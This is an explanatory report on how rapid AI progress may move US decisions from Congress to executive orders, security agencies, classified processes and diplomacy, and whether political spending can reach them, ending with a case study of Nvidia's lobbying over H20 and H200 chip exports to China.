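# How fast AI progress moves decisions to presidents, defense agencies and diplomats, and whether political money can reach them

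## Who can decide about AI, and with what powers

Governments pass laws on the artificial intelligence (AI) that companies may build and sell, control exports of chips and software, buy AI systems for their own militaries and offices, and negotiate with one another about AI's dangers. Most of the companies that train the most capable, or "frontier", models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are based in the United States. Congress writes federal law there, the fifty state legislatures write state laws, and the president directs the agencies that carry out federal law.

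According to one argument, fast AI progress would move important decisions out of legislatures and into four other channels: executive orders, defense and security agencies, classified processes, and diplomacy between states. Fast progress here means that AI capability rises so quickly that these decisions must be made within months. The shift would matter a good deal to anyone who spends money on politics to change how governments treat AI, since that money is usually aimed at legislators and candidates. Whether it can influence decisions made through the other channels depends first on the law, which determines who holds each power and who can overrule them.

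### Statutes and executive orders

A statute is a law that Congress has passed, with the president's signature or over a veto. It can place new duties on private people and companies, spend public money, and displace state law (preemption).

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a primer for members of Congress, explains that an order has the force of law only where it draws on a power the president already holds under the Constitution or a statute. In 1952, for example, the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's order for his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to avert a strike during the Korean War. Courts still use the test from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case, which says that a president has the most power when acting with Congress's authorization, has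 uncertain authority when Congress has said nothing, and has the least power when acting against Congress's will.

An executive order also cannot draw more from the Treasury than Congress has appropriated, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024). In December 2025, President Trump signed an order against state regulation of AI, but it did not and could not preempt any state law, as Bullock (2025) points out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*. It could tell the Justice Department to sue states and tell agencies to look for grants they might withhold. Months earlier, the R Street Institute, which supports preemption, had argued in *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) that the reach of executive orders was limited and that Congress would have to authorize preemption itself.

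A president can issue an executive order quickly. By custom, the White House budget office and the Justice Department's lawyers review a draft first, but Richards notes that presidents have skipped these steps without legal consequence. A later president can undo an order just as quickly. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell their workers that they did not have to join a union. Clinton revoked the rule in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Obama revoked it again in 2009.

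### Delegated authority

Most of a president's power over private companies is delegated authority, which Congress has granted to the executive by statute. A president can invoke these statutes without a new vote in Congress, even if they are decades old. The important ones for AI cover exports, economic emergencies and defense production.

**Export control.** The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president restrict exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, without an emergency. Unlike earlier export laws, it never expires. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) describes how licence applications are decided. The Commerce Department receives the application, and the departments of State, Defense and Energy may review it, with 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If they disagree, the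 case goes through two committees to a board of cabinet secretaries, which decides by majority vote. A member who loses the vote can appeal to the president. The agencies must finish within 90 days, but the president has no deadline.

Export law covers software and knowledge as well as hardware, and it applies to people inside the United States. If a company in California releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer in its own office, the government treats this as an export to the engineer's home country. In 2026 the government issued its first export order on AI models.

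Courts and Congress have little power to review export-control decisions. The U.S. Code exempts export-control functions, with narrow exceptions, from the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to consult the public on new rules and lets people challenge agency decisions in court. A company denied a licence can still appeal within the Commerce Department or bring constitutional claims. Two congressional committees receive advance notice when the president proposes to amend the regulations, but Congress has no vote on individual chip sales. Some members want to change that. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress 30 days to review and block exports of advanced AI chips to China and several other countries, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance*. The committee approved the bill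 in January 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) compared the proposed oversight to the way Congress reviews arms sales.

**Emergency economic powers.** To use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The act then allows the president to investigate, block, regulate or prohibit a wide range of transactions and trade in which foreigners have an interest. Fergusson and colleagues report that presidents relied on emergency declarations to keep the export-control system running for most of the 24 years before 2018, when Congress had let the old export law lapse.

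Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, so in practice this takes two-thirds of both chambers. The courts have been a stronger check. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026), the majority relied mostly on the statute's wording, reasoning that to "regulate" imports does not ordinarily mean to tax them and that none of the neighboring verbs refers to raising revenue. Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress for actions of vast economic or political significance.

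The ruling is probably less of an obstacle for AI policy than it looks, because a ban on sending a technology abroad is the sort of blocking power that the majority described as IEEPA's ordinary use. President Trump announced the first of these tariffs in February 2025. The lower courts ruled against the tariffs but paused their own rulings, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court decided. Judicial review worked, but it took about a year, which is late in a field where several generations of models come out in that time.

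The Defense Production Act (DPA), passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense and require companies to put defense contracts ahead of other work. The president must judge that national defense requires these steps but does not have to declare an emergency. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met. "National defense" has been interpreted broadly. In April 2020, President Trump used the act to protect the supply of meat and poultry during the pandemic.

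Congress's main check on the Defense Production Act is that most of its powers lapse unless Congress renews them. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two recent gaps, the latest in October and November 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), Congress then moved the expiry date from January to September 30, 2026, with a few provisions exempt. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in August that a House bill would add five years and rewrite parts of the act. Each renewal gives legislators, and so lobbyists, a chance to influence an executive power.

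President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), in the Federal Register, used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their training runs, their "red-team" tests (attempts to make a model misbehave) and their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) reported that the administration justified this by the national-security threat from AI. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, replied that there was no national emergency on AI. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, a member from South Carolina called the order illegal, citing the attorneys general of 20 states. The member argued that the act exists for wars and temporary emergencies, whereas AI is not going away, so the new power had no natural end. The House oversight committee was divided on the question, The Washington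 Times (2024) reported.

Rounds's point is the weaker of the two, because the act concerns national defense and does not require a declared emergency. The South Carolina member's is harder to answer, but the order made fairly light use of the act. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, it relied on Title VII, which covers information-gathering, and not Title I, which contains the power to compel production. President Trump repealed the order when he returned to office in January 2025, before any court had ruled on the dispute. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think old statutes are not enough for requirements much heavier than reporting. They expect that, under the major questions doctrine, Congress will have to pass a new law before any agency can require approval for the release of AI models. They also worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for the technology, but the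 government's faster powers are legally fragile.

### Purchases, secrets and diplomacy

The government also has power as a customer. An agency that buys an AI system can write conditions into the contract, or take its business elsewhere, without issuing a regulation. Bush's union notice of 1992 relied on this power, applying to companies because they held government contracts. Congress sets the budget and the rules of competition, and a losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. This power applies only to companies that want government business, although a frontier developer may find that business hard to give up.

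Classification legally restricts information to people with clearance. Most of the rules come from an executive order and cover information that the government owns or controls, so a private laboratory's research normally falls outside them. The main exception is nuclear research, which the Atomic Energy Act can restrict even when it is private. Mark and Scher treat that act as a precedent for classifying AI research, but they note that courts presume a ban on publication violates the First Amendment unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. When the criteria for a decision are classified, people without clearance also have less influence over it, because they cannot argue with the criteria in any detail.

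The Constitution gives the president the lead in diplomacy, with the power to make treaties and to appoint and receive ambassadors. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, but presidents conclude most modern international agreements without using the treaty process. Their power to enforce international commitments at home is more limited. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), Richards recounts, the Supreme Court gave no legal effect to a presidential memorandum meant to enforce a ruling of the International Court of Justice, because neither the Constitution nor Congress had given the president that power. Likewise, an informal understanding with China could commit officials to talk or to exchange warnings, but it would still need the backing of some statute to bind American companies.

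| Channel | Who signs | What the public sees | Check by Congress | Check by courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive orders | The president | Usually the full text in the Federal Register; orders directed only at federal agencies or staff are exempt | A new statute, subject to veto; refusal of funds | Suits against the agencies that carry out the order |
| Defense and security agencies | Cabinet secretaries and officials below them | Regulations and many contract awards; licence files stay confidential | Budgets, hearings, expiry dates, notice to committees | Contract protests; little review of export decisions |
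| Classified processes | The president, agency heads and their delegates | Often nothing, sometimes a summary | Closed briefings to committees | Rare; judges tend to defer, and the government can withhold evidence |
| Diplomacy | The president, the secretary of state or an envoy | Treaties and most binding agreements; perhaps only a press statement for an informal understanding | Senate consent to treaties; reports on other agreements | Rare on foreign policy itself; more likely when an agreement touches private rights at home |

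### Lobbying and electoral spending

Lobbying is paid contact with officials to influence a decision. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbyists to register and file quarterly reports. It covers contacts with Congress and also with the president, White House staff, cabinet secretaries, senior political appointees, generals and admirals. The reports list the agency and the subject, but not which official the lobbyist met or when. Contacts with career licensing officers are usually not covered, because those officers rank too low. The act also exempts any contact that a lobbyist could not report without revealing information the law keeps secret, an exemption made for classified work. A chief executive who telephones the president generally does not have to register, because the act counts someone as a lobbyist only if they spend at least a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying.

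Electoral spending is money that people give to candidates or spend to help or defeat them. Federal law caps what an individual may give a candidate and forbids corporations to give to federal candidates directly. Since two court decisions in 2010, however, political committees called super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must name their donors, but a donor may be a nonprofit that keeps its own donors private. Companies with federal contracts may not give even to super PACs, though their executives may give their own money.

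Political money can reach anyone who stands for election, including members of Congress, governors, state legislators and the president. The officials who review export licences and the officers who manage contracts are not elected, and paying them would be a bribe or a breach of ethics rules. Electoral spending can affect them only indirectly, through the president who appoints their superiors and the legislators who confirm those superiors and vote on budgets. It has less influence on a second-term president, who may still want money for the party and allies but whom the Constitution bars from being elected again.

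### The European Union and China

The European Union divides power over AI between its own institutions and its member states. The European Parliament and the member governments together adopted the AI Act in 2024, a kind of law that an American president could not issue alone. It binds companies across the Union, and the European Commission enforces its rules on general-purpose models. But the act excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defense or national-security purposes, because the Union's treaties leave national security to each member state. National authorities also decide most export licences, under a common EU regulation. A company can lobby in Brussels over its duties under the AI Act, but on military AI it has to deal with 27 governments.

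In China, legislation and executive decisions are much less clearly separated. The National People's Congress passes broad laws on subjects like cybersecurity and data, while ministries write most of the detailed rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the binding 2023 rules on generative AI without a vote in the legislature. Communist Party commissions rank above the ministries and set strategy, and courts do not hear suits that challenge a regulation directly. China has no competitive national elections, so it has no American-style election spending. Companies seek influence by commenting on draft rules, building ties to ministries and taking seats in official bodies. For example, Lei Jun, the founder of the electronics and AI company Xiaomi, has served in the National People's Congress.

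## Why fast progress would take decisions away from legislatures

Congress has the power to settle most questions about AI by statute. Since 2024, several writers have predicted that AI will develop too quickly for Congress to do so, and that the president and the security agencies will decide instead. They disagree about how abrupt the change will be and how much influence Congress will keep.

### Who has made the argument

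In *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would lead an effort to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The main companies would merge their work more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture run like a defense contract, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner thought regulation might be appropriate if AI developed slowly. If it developed quickly, he argued, officials would face life-or-death choices on ambiguous data while the facts changed every week, and a bureaucracy that spends years on safety standards could not keep up. He called almost all political activity around AI outside the government project "a sideshow". He still expected Congress to take part, because the project would need trillions of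 dollars, and he suggested that the Senate confirm its leading officials.

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that Aschenbrenner's forecast rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. But the argument that fast progress takes decisions away from legislatures can hold even if AI advances later than he forecast. It requires only that important decisions have to be made within months, as some did in 2026.

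A less dramatic idea, also from 2024, is "soft nationalization", in which the government would not need to take over AI companies because it could get what it wanted with lighter controls and tighten them as its worries grew. To oversee a company, officials could monitor its key figures, then station permanent liaisons inside it (the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants), then demand board seats, and finally appoint its executives. To control research, they could require reports on large training runs, then prior approval, then a licence, and in the extreme case ban runs above a certain size. The early steps look like ordinary regulation, and it is hard to say at which step a company stops being private.

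*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario about an invented company, OpenBrain. In February 2027, OpenBrain shows its newest model to the National Security Council and the Defense Department, because by then almost nobody outside the executive branch could stop the company. In July, rival companies push for immediate regulation, but the president already backs OpenBrain. In October, a whistleblower leaks a memo about a dangerous new model to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, while the White House sets up an oversight committee by expanding OpenBrain's contract. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a footnote that Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed to step in. The scenario is useful mainly because it spells out who knows what, and when. It is not evidence that any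 of this will happen, and the median forecasts of Kokotajlo and colleagues were somewhat later than the scenario's dates.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) expects US government control of AI companies to grow "less through legislation and more through ad hoc crisis response". It describes three stages. The government first gets information about models through reporting and testing, then gains a say over who may use them, and later draws the companies into classified work. Outright seizure would become a serious option only if these stages failed or a crisis struck. Four developments could speed up the growth of control: a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a major training run that officials learn of too late, military dependence on the models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.

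Aschenbrenner imagined something close to a single decision made near the top, whereas soft nationalization would take dozens of smaller decisions in different agencies. Some of these would need rules, contracts or budgets that outsiders who want to influence the outcome can see and contest.

These accounts combine several causes, and it helps to separate them because only some depend on the speed of AI.

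### Slow legislatures

The European Union's AI Act shows how long a large statute can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 without rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released nineteen months later. Legislators added such rules during the negotiations. The act came into force in August 2024, and the duties on general-purpose models began to apply a year later.

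| Decision | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission's proposal, April 21, 2021 | Entry into force, August 1, 2024 | 1,198 days |
| Biden's order on AI | Release of ChatGPT, November 30, 2022 | Signature, October 30, 2023 | 334 days |
| California's SB 53 on frontier AI | Introduction, January 2025 | Signature, September 2025 | About nine months |
| Trump's order on testing frontier models | Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, April 2026 | Signature, early June 2026 | About two months |
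| USA PATRIOT Act | Attacks of September 11, 2001 | Signature, October 26, 2001 | 45 days |

AI capability can change a great deal in the 1,198 days the AI Act took. *AI 2027* cites measurements by METR, a research group that tracks the length of coding tasks AI can handle, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. Over 1,198 days, it would grow roughly 50-fold at the slower rate and roughly 900-fold at the faster one. New models also arrive faster than most bills move through a legislature. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that OpenAI's o3 scored 25% on a test of very hard mathematics, on which a model released months earlier had scored 2%. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it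 considered the model too dangerous. By June it had released Fable 5, a public version of the next Mythos model.

Congress was behind the White House in June 2026. The White House had withdrawn a draft of the testing order in late May, and the president signed a slightly modified version less than two weeks later. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) dates from the same week as the order, but it was only a discussion draft, with no bill number yet. According to Axios, the 269-page text would require large developers to plan for risks before releasing new models and would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. OpenAI evidently thought Congress still mattered. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reports that the company published its own proposal for a federal law that week, while its chief executive,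 Sam Altman, met congressional leaders.

But Congress sometimes acts quickly. It passed the PATRIOT Act faster than the White House produced the testing order. During the Covid pandemic, Aschenbrenner's favorite comparison, it appropriated trillions of dollars within weeks of the first American lockdowns. The executive can also be slow. Aschenbrenner recounts that Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb in 1939, but the government at first gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research and did not begin a full-scale effort until December 1941.

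Disagreement in Congress can look like slowness. In May 2025 the House passed an early version of a moratorium on state AI laws, but Congress later removed it from the budget bill. In November, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025), Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill at the last minute. Congress had time to decide, but supporters of preemption didn't have the votes, so faster procedures would not have helped them. Slowness does keep Congress out of decisions that must be made within weeks, but Congress can also act that fast when its members are frightened and agree on what to do.

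### Secret information

In Kokotajlo and Lifland's *AI 2027*, the only people who know what OpenBrain's second model can do are 200 employees and 50 government officials from the White House, the Defense and Energy departments, the cybersecurity agency and the government's AI testing institute. None of them are legislators. Members of Congress in that position could not vote against a plan they did not know existed.

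The government similarly restricted access to Fable 5 for a time. It told Anthropic that it believed it had learned of a way around the model's safeguards, but gave no evidence or details. Cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and the White House seem to have improvised the decision, according to the Cairo Review.

Secrecy is partly a choice, however, because presidents write most of the classification rules and can brief the intelligence committees in Congress. Companies have also disclosed a lot voluntarily. The public knew about Mythos because Anthropic announced what it could do. Legislatures can also demand information. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that California requires developers to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports go to state officials rather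 than the legislature, but the legislature decided what they must contain. Fast progress makes secrecy a bigger problem mainly because a company can use a model internally for months before anyone outside learns what it can do.

### Emergencies

A crisis gives the executive a reason to act first, because officials can respond to a cyberattack or the theft of a model the same day and the public expects them to. The Cairo Review argues that each dispute over a dangerous capability gives agencies a reason to seek more say over releases, and that a gap in authority usually leads to new powers.

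Legislatures still vote in emergencies, as Congress did in 2001 and 2020, but both times Congress gave the executive a great deal of discretion. The PATRIOT Act expanded the government's surveillance powers, and the main pandemic law gave the Treasury up to $500 billion to support businesses, states and cities. Congress may therefore respond to an emergency with one quick, broad vote and leave officials to make the detailed choices for years afterward. A lobbyist who was too late to influence that vote would have to lobby the agency instead.

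### Powers already in the statute book

Presidents usually try the powers they already have before asking Congress for more. For AI, the obvious one is the Defense Production Act. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government, without formally owning any AI company, could use the act to control so much computing power that nobody outside a government project could train a frontier model. She adds that a literal reading of the act seems to allow this, but that its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. In *AI 2027*, the White House draws up a plan to use the act to take data centers from weaker companies and give them to OpenBrain, though according to a footnote this would be a legal and political nightmare if the companies' chief executives resisted.

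The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute, reads the act more narrowly. It argues that before Biden's 2023 order on AI, presidents had used the act for shortages of physical goods and for production crises, and that the act did not authorize parts of the order. If that is right, the executive has less delegated authority than the forecasts assume. But a disputed power can still be useful to a president, because companies have to decide whether to comply long before a court rules.

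Presidents turn to old statutes whether progress is fast or slow. President Trump based his 2025 emergency tariffs on a 1977 law, for reasons that had little to do with new technology. Fast progress makes these statutes more important because a new law designed for the problem is less likely to be ready.

### Rivalry with China

Officials who treat a technology as part of a contest with another state tend to hand it to the security agencies, however quickly it is developing. In October 2022 the US executive branch restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Speakers in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* recall that this was a month before ChatGPT came out, so public alarm at the pace of AI cannot explain the restrictions. Presidents can also turn a security question back into a commercial one. Babic and Wong (2026) report that in December 2025 President Trump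 said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a 25% fee on sales.

Companies helped to create this sense of rivalry. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, bought the day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025, with the message to the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". *Against Aschenbrenner* draws on securitization theory, which holds that a danger becomes a security issue only when influential people persuade others to see it as one. A company that persuades officials in this way can therefore change who makes a decision, as well as what they decide.

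The Cairo Review expects China to steer its AI companies without seizing them. Beijing can already direct them through model registration, procurement, computing resources and informal guidance, and a takeover might drive away the engineers it needs. So China's legislature has less power to lose. But each government may see the other's growing control over its companies as preparation for conflict and tighten its own.

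Even a deliberate slowdown might not return decisions to Congress. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a later scenario from Kokotajlo's team, a verified deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from the next few years to 2040 (discussed in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Presidents and diplomats would have to negotiate that deal.

### Atomic energy and the hydrogen bomb

The United States made two major decisions about nuclear technology within five years, one in Congress and one in secret. Scientists campaigned on both.

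In October 1945, two months after Hiroshima, the War Department backed a bill that would have given military officers a large role in atomic research and set heavy penalties for breaking secrecy. The House Military Affairs Committee tried to finish its hearings in one day. Some of the most senior Manhattan Project scientists, including Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, endorsed the bill, but many of their younger colleagues in Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos opposed it. The opponents formed associations, went to Washington, taught legislators some nuclear physics, spoke to reporters and asked the public to write to Congress. They had little money, but legislators wanted to understand the bomb and the scientists could explain it.

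Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut, who led a new special committee on atomic energy, introduced a rival bill in December, and President Truman came to support it. Congress added a committee to represent the military and passed the bill. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946, 302 days after asking Congress for a law. The act put atomic energy under a commission of five civilians, as the scientists had wanted. It also made most information about nuclear weapons secret by default and allowed production of the weapons only at the president's direction.

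In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and American officials began to argue about whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful. At the end of October, the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, met and recommended against a crash program. All eight members present agreed, and three of the five commissioners were also opposed. Truman asked the secretaries of state and defense and the commission's chairman to review the question. On January 31, 1950, 130 days after he had told the public about the Soviet test, Truman met with the three men for a few minutes and decided to go ahead.

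Scientists outside the review had almost no way to take part. A senator had mentioned the new bomb on television in November, so newspaper readers knew the question existed, but the technical and military arguments stayed secret. In February, after Truman had decided, twelve prominent physicists, including Hans Bethe, published a statement urging the country to promise never to use the bomb first.

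People with clearance did lobby. The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence pressed officials to build the bomb, and so did McMahon, who by then chaired Congress's joint committee on atomic energy. Access did not guarantee success, since Oppenheimer's committee had as much access as any scientists in the country and still lost the argument.

The scientists' defeat had causes besides the secret process. By 1950 the Soviet Union had the atomic bomb, the public was frightened, and the scientists were divided. An open debate in Congress might well have ended the same way, because McMahon and others on his committee strongly favored the hydrogen bomb. But the secrecy did deprive opponents of any chance to build support, which had worked for them in 1946.

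The decision on the hydrogen bomb also went to Truman less because of speed than because the information was secret and a statute had already given him the authority. The United States did not test a full-scale hydrogen bomb until November 1952, so Congress had time for a debate as long as the one in 1946. If the same holds for AI, slower progress alone would not bring classified decisions back to Congress.

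### What the executive still cannot do

The clearest objection is that an order cannot make new law. The Cairo Review describes the testing order of June 2026, for example, as a voluntary arrangement under which companies give the government access to certain models for 30 days before release, and the order explicitly rejects a licensing system. Yet several AI executives reportedly believe that the government now expects early access whether or not the law requires it. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that companies might go along because the White House can cut red tape for them, help with their security, displace state laws and perhaps slow down their competitors. A president therefore has considerable power over companies that need favors, but less over a company willing to go to court.

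Courts do stop presidents, but the Supreme Court stopped the emergency tariffs only after about a year. Lawyers advising the next president on an emergency AI order will have to account for that ruling.

Congress's control over spending gives it less power when private investors pay. Aschenbrenner is almost right that Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project. In 1944 the War Department told a few congressional leaders so that they could get the funding approved without questions. Private investors pay for most frontier AI, so a president who only wants to test or restrict models needs much less from Congress. The House draft of June 2026 would give the government's AI testing center $100 million a year, a tiny fraction of what companies spend on data centers. A national project of the kind Aschenbrenner imagined would need an enormous budget, which Congress would have to approve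 openly or find a way to hide.

State legislatures and the European Union have also acted, although the EU has moved slowly. California and New York both passed frontier AI laws in 2025, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* notes that these laws generally remain in force unless Congress preempts them. So the argument is too broad if it means that legislatures would lose all of AI policy. It is much more plausible for military use, exports and urgent restrictions on particular models, which states can do little about and which the EU largely leaves to its members.

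### Speed or presidential style

The last objection is that President Trump may prefer to govern by order. He signed more than 200 executive orders in 2025, about as many as in his whole first term and more than Biden signed in four years. Most had nothing to do with AI. The R Street Institute reports that his administration acquired stakes or "golden shares" in a dozen companies within a year, including Intel and U.S. Steel, and used its U.S. Steel share to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. Steelmaking is not a fast-moving technology, so if the president treats steel and AI the same way, the speed of AI cannot be the main reason he governs by order.

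Presidential style is only part of the explanation, because two presidents with very different habits have used executive powers on AI. The Biden administration imposed the chip controls of 2022 and issued the AI order of 2023. Britain has a different system, and in 2023 its government also acted without a statute when it set up an institute to test frontier models.

Trump's own change of course is better evidence that fast AI progress prompts executive action. In January 2025 he revoked Biden's order, which had required companies to share safety-test results. In June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, he signed an order inviting companies to submit their models for testing before release. His constant liking for executive orders may explain why he used one, but the models' new capabilities explain why he acted on testing at all. His December 2025 order against state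 AI laws is weaker evidence. It came weeks after the attempt to put preemption into the defense bill, so a stalemate in Congress explains it better than any new model does.

More cases would help separate the effect of AI's speed from that of a president's style. If speed matters, executive actions on AI should follow jumps in capability more often than they follow failed bills, and other governments should turn to their security agencies at about the same time. If style matters more, the number of orders should fall under a president who prefers to work with Congress, even while AI keeps improving quickly. The most informative case would be such a president facing a model like Mythos. If that president acted by order within weeks but left steel and tariffs to Congress, it would be strong evidence that speed was the cause.

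## Selling AI chips to China: a company lobbies the president

Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train and run frontier AI models. In April 2025 the US government stopped it from selling one of its weaker AI chips, the H20, to China. By January 2026 the government had allowed H20 sales again in return for a share of the revenue, and had also allowed sales of the much more powerful H200. Congress did not vote on any of these steps. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump in person and got most of what he asked for, although Nvidia then sold very few of the chips to China.

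### The H20

After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, Nvidia designed weaker ones that stayed within the limits, including the H20. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and on April 14 it said the requirement would last indefinitely. The Commerce Department can impose a requirement like this by writing to the company, without publishing a rule. The public learned of the H20 requirement on April 15 from a securities filing, in which Nvidia said it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion.

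Huang had tried to prevent the restriction. On April 4 he attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, where seats reportedly cost $1 million each. On April 9 NPR reported that the White House had dropped its plan to restrict the H20 after Huang promised to invest in American data centers, but the government told Nvidia about the licence requirement that same day. On April 14 Nvidia announced that it and its partners would build up to $500 billion of AI hardware in the United States over four years, and the government made the requirement indefinite that day. Neither the dinner nor the pledge prevented the restriction, though they may have made the administration more willing to listen to Huang later.

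He also took his case to Congress. In a closed meeting that spring, he and the House Foreign Affairs Committee discussed how restrictions on Nvidia could make the chips of its Chinese rival Huawei more competitive, according to Today Headline's *Nvidia raises concerns about Huawei's growing AI chip capabilities with US lawmakers*.

Huang met Trump again on July 10. Four days later Nvidia said the government had assured the company that it would grant H20 licences. The timing suggests that the meeting mattered, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave two other reasons for the decision. He said the H20 was part of a trade deal in which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets, and that selling China weaker chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. Huang had made the second argument himself, so he may have persuaded officials even if the trade deal determined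 the timing.

The August agreement is much better documented. According to press reports, Huang saw Trump on August 6 and Commerce began to issue licences two days later. Trump then told reporters that he had asked for 20% of the sales revenue and that Huang had bargained him down to 15%. Nvidia's competitor Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) accepted the same terms. In December AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said the company had licences and was ready to pay, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025).

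The legal basis for the 15% was doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee to consider a licence application. Nvidia told investors in late August that officials expected at least 15% of the revenue but had published no regulation requiring it. There was little revenue to share anyway, because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20.

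### How officials decide on a licence

Even if the president promises to allow a sale, the company can't ship until the Commerce Department grants a licence, after the usual review by other departments. If the departments disagree, the dispute goes first to a committee, where the chair, a Commerce official, decides alone. The departments vote only if one of them appeals that decision.

A president rarely needs to overrule a vote, because he appoints the people who vote and can tell them what he wants. He can also have Commerce change the standard reviewers apply. Applications to sell most advanced chips to China faced a "presumption of denial", which means reviewers refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. Under "case-by-case review", they can approve any sale that meets the published conditions.

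Licence files are confidential, so outsiders can read the published standard but not see which Chinese companies met it. Congressional committees can request the files, and one chairman released some of them in November 2026.

### The H200

The H200 has more than six times the raw computing power of the H20. On December 3, 2025, Huang discussed export controls with Trump and then met privately with Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee. He told reporters that Nvidia could not offer China degraded chips because Chinese customers would not accept them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said Huang was not an objective source on the question.

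Trump announced on December 8 that he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government. The Commerce Department's rule took effect on January 15, 2026. It moved the H200 and a comparable AMD chip to case-by-case review, capped the volume of each chip sold to China at 50% of its U.S. sales volume, and required outside testing and checks on customers (Mills 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*).

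This time the government collected its share as an import duty, which Trump imposed by proclamation the day before the rule took effect. Factories in Taiwan make the chips, so those that pass through the United States for testing can be taxed on arrival. That probably avoids the ban on export taxes. It also suggests that government lawyers had noticed the problem with the 15%.

The released files show that by May 11 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Pentagon now counts both buyers among China's military companies. Nvidia and AMD had delivered none of these chips by May, and in July an official told Congress that exports were "minimal". Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China.

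Chinese restrictions are part of the explanation. In an August securities filing, Nvidia reported that the Chinese government had restricted sales of some H200 products to customers in China, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Huang had influenced the American decision, but the sales also needed Beijing's agreement.

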